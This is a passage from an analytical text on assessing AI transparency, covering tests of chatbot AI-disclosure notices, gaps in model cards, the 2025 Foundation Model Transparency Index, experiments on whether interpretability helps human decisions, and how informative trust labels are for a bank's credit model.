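The Commission considers a chatbot's disclosure inadequate if it appears only in the terms and conditions, just calls the chatbot an "assistant", or is a general line on the website such as "Services on this website use AI". A technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" is also insufficient by itself. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects that reminders will probably be necessary in financial advice and complaints handling. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI system whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this.

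An assessor could test the bank's chatbot in steps:

1. Open every channel as a new customer, including the phone line and the app on a small screen, and record when the notice appears.
2. Ask the chatbot whether it is human, in different words and languages and at different points in a conversation.
3. Act confused without asking, for example by writing "Will you be at the branch tomorrow?"
4. Request a human employee, then return to the chatbot, and check that the customer can tell which of them is answering.
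5. Recruit people like the bank's customers, give them an ordinary task such as disputing a charge, and ask them afterwards who answered them.

For the second step, 300 attempts without a false answer would again put the failure rate below about 1 per cent. An assessor can also check the bank's logs to see whether the notice appeared in real sessions, since a provider might fix only the channels it expects the assessor to try.

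Only the last step tests understanding. Suppose 90 of 100 participants know that they dealt with AI. The true rate among similar customers is then probably between 83 and 94 per cent. But if eight of the ten who did not know are among the 20 participants over 75, the failure rate in that age group is 40 per cent. The Commission requires providers to take age and disability into account, so the assessor should report this group separately. Another 100 people should use the chatbot with the notice switched off. If 88 of them also recognise it as AI, the notice makes very little difference.

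The Commission's guidance on chatbots defines a clear notice as one that people find noticeable and easy to understand. Screenshots alone cannot show that a notice meets this definition, yet the guidance does not require a test with users or set a pass mark. It also warns of "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them.

### What model cards leave out

A chatbot notice can be one sentence long, but explaining what a model can do and where it fails takes more space. Developers often publish this information in a model card, which has sections such as intended use and ethical considerations. The format dates from 2019, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face uses it. Most readers of these cards are developers who want to build the model into their own products, so a card serves roughly the same purpose as the instructions for deployers under Article 13.

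*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares the contents of model cards with guidelines. It derives 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, including ALTAI, and from three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten model cards. Five of the cards were a random sample from 22 that the earlier studies had highlighted as good, and the other five came from the 30 most popular models on Hugging Face in early 2025.

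| Information | Cards that include it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Quality of the data, the training or the results | 10 |
| Architecture and algorithms | 7 |
| How to use the model correctly | 7 |
| Some assessment of risks | 6 |
| Training and evaluation data | 5 |
| Audit procedures or results | 1 |
| Where, how and when the developer obtained the training data | 0 |
| How the developer logs changes to the model and data | 0 |
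| How, and for whom, the model generates explanations | 0 |
| How the developer tested the quality of explanations | 0 |
| Certification | 0 |

Almost all the cards also described intended uses, though fewer discussed limitations. Overall, they covered capabilities well but barely addressed traceability and did not address explainability. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat the cards partly as marketing. That would fit the pattern, since a list of changed data files does not help to attract users the way a high accuracy figure does.

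Ten cards are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, finding none that mention explainability would be compatible with up to 26 per cent of all cards mentioning it. However, half of them came from a list of good examples, which makes the result more striking. A stronger reservation is that all ten cards referred readers to other documents, which may contain some of the missing information. A bank that wanted to explain a model's outputs to its loan officers would have to look for that information elsewhere, and it could not learn from these cards whether anyone had certified the model.

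Cards for the largest models can instead be too long. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra runs to 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns the cards for 28 models into trading cards so that people can compare them. It takes about two hours to read. Such a card may be useful to an assessor, but few of the bank's customers will open it.

### Scoring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how complete the disclosures are from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that run products such as chatbots and image generators. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure.

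The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers wrote reports on six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and then discussed disagreements. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

The two scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 judgements. Some of that agreement is chance, because two people who awarded points at random at the initial average rate of 31 per cent would agree 57 per cent of the time. Still, the scorers were much more consistent than the four ALTAI assessments of the Norwegian recommender. They worked from the same documents, and each indicator came with a definition, notes and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Assessors seem able to judge completeness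 reliably if the list is specific enough.

| Area | Indicators | Mean score | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other resources | 34 | 9.2 | 27 per cent |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46 per cent |
| Use of the model and its effects | 36 | 17.8 | 49 per cent |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 41. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a good test result comes from memorized test material.

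The average had been 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the fall as a loss of transparency, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several stricter. The group of companies changed too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies it scored for the first time got 32, 26, 14 and 14 points, and without them the average would have been about 49. Individual cases are better evidence of a real decline. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

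A company earns a point in the Index for disclosing something, but the scorers did not test whether the disclosure was true. A company can even earn the point for energy use by disclosing that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. No indicator covers explanations of single outputs. The closest one covers whether users can see intermediate text such as the chain of thought, which may not reflect how the model reached its output. A bank can therefore learn little from IBM's 95 about whether it could explain a refusal based on an IBM model. The scores are for the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and several companies have since released newer ones.

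### Whether people decide better with more information

Even people who read complete information may not benefit from it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They showed participants models that worked identically but differed in the number of inputs and in whether their internal workings were visible.

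Participants who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This is a problem for the expectation behind the AI Act that people who can interpret a high-risk system's output will be better able to oversee it. It is also a problem for user studies like the one in the Fraunhofer catalogue, where participants confirm that explanations are clear. A loan officer could find an explanation clear and predict the next score correctly, yet still approve a mistaken refusal because the explanation looks orderly.

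The result need not conflict with the pneumonia project, where a readable model let researchers find the dangerous asthma rule. Those researchers were experts who examined the model itself, while the participants had to judge a model's predictions. A readable model can greatly help an assessor without helping the officer who sees one score at a time.

Shortening an explanation may not help people judge a model. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants used explanations to judge which model was more accurate. The number of inputs shown had no detectable effect, although the simplest explanation method, a form of linear regression, worked best. Cutting a refusal letter from ten reasons to four might therefore help an applicant follow the model without helping her judge its quality.

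An assessor can test whether an explanation helps loan officers by planting errors in the applications they review. Suppose 60 officers each review 20 applications, four of which contain a serious mistake, such as a monthly income of €190 where the form says €1,900. Half the officers see the score with an explanation and half see only the score. If officers without the explanation catch three of the four mistakes on average and those with it catch two, the explanation is doing harm, even if the officers like it. The assessor should also count how often each group overrules correct scores, because an officer who rejected every score would catch all the mistakes.

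Both published experiments are several years old and tested numerical models. Language models write much more fluent explanations, so people may find it even harder to question their wrong answers.

### Labels for people who will not read the evidence

If most people will never read a model card, a label could show them that somebody competent has checked the system. But it could also raise their trust without giving them better grounds for it. For example, a loan applicant may easily mistake the CE marking on a credit model that its provider assessed itself for independent approval.

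How informative a label is depends on what the assessor tested. Suppose 100 lenders apply for a label that promises true reasons for refusals, and 70 of them give true reasons. If the assessor checks only that the letters contain reasons, all 100 lenders get the label, and the chance that a labelled lender is truthful is still 70 per cent. If the assessor instead tests the reasons against the models, and passes 65 of the 70 truthful lenders and five of the other 30, then 65 of the 70 labelled lenders are truthful, or 93 per cent. Loan applicants who trust the first label as much as the second become less careful without learning anything about whether the lender's reasons are true.

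A survey showing that labels raise trust does not show whether they inform people, because a worthless label might raise trust just as much. A better experiment would show one group a label based on tests of the model and another group a label based on paperwork, each with a sentence about what the assessor checked. If trust rises equally in both groups, people are responding to the presence of a label rather than to what was checked.

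Supporters of labels can reply that people sensibly rely on marks like this all the time. Hardly anyone who buys a kettle reads the test report, but it is enough that some people could read it and would object publicly if it were wrong. Journalists, consumer groups, competitors and academics might do this for AI systems, but they need the criteria and the audit results. The Transparency Index shows that publishing both is feasible. Its team releases the definition of every indicator and a report on every company, so anyone can check the scores.

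This reply is convincing only when the results are public. If the assessor publishes nothing except the pass, outsiders have no way to discover that it checked paperwork, and the kettle comparison fails. A short label can still include the most important results. For the bank's credit model, it might read:

- Credit model 4.2, tested by an independent assessor in March 2028.
- Records: the assessor reproduced 20 of 20 past decisions.
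- Reasons: resetting the stated reason lowered the risk as promised in 297 of 300 cases.
- Notices: 90 of 100 customers knew that a model had scored them.

An applicant might read only the label's first line, but a consumer group could ask about the three failed cases and the ten customers. The label would also need a link to a page showing whether the bank still uses version 4.2.
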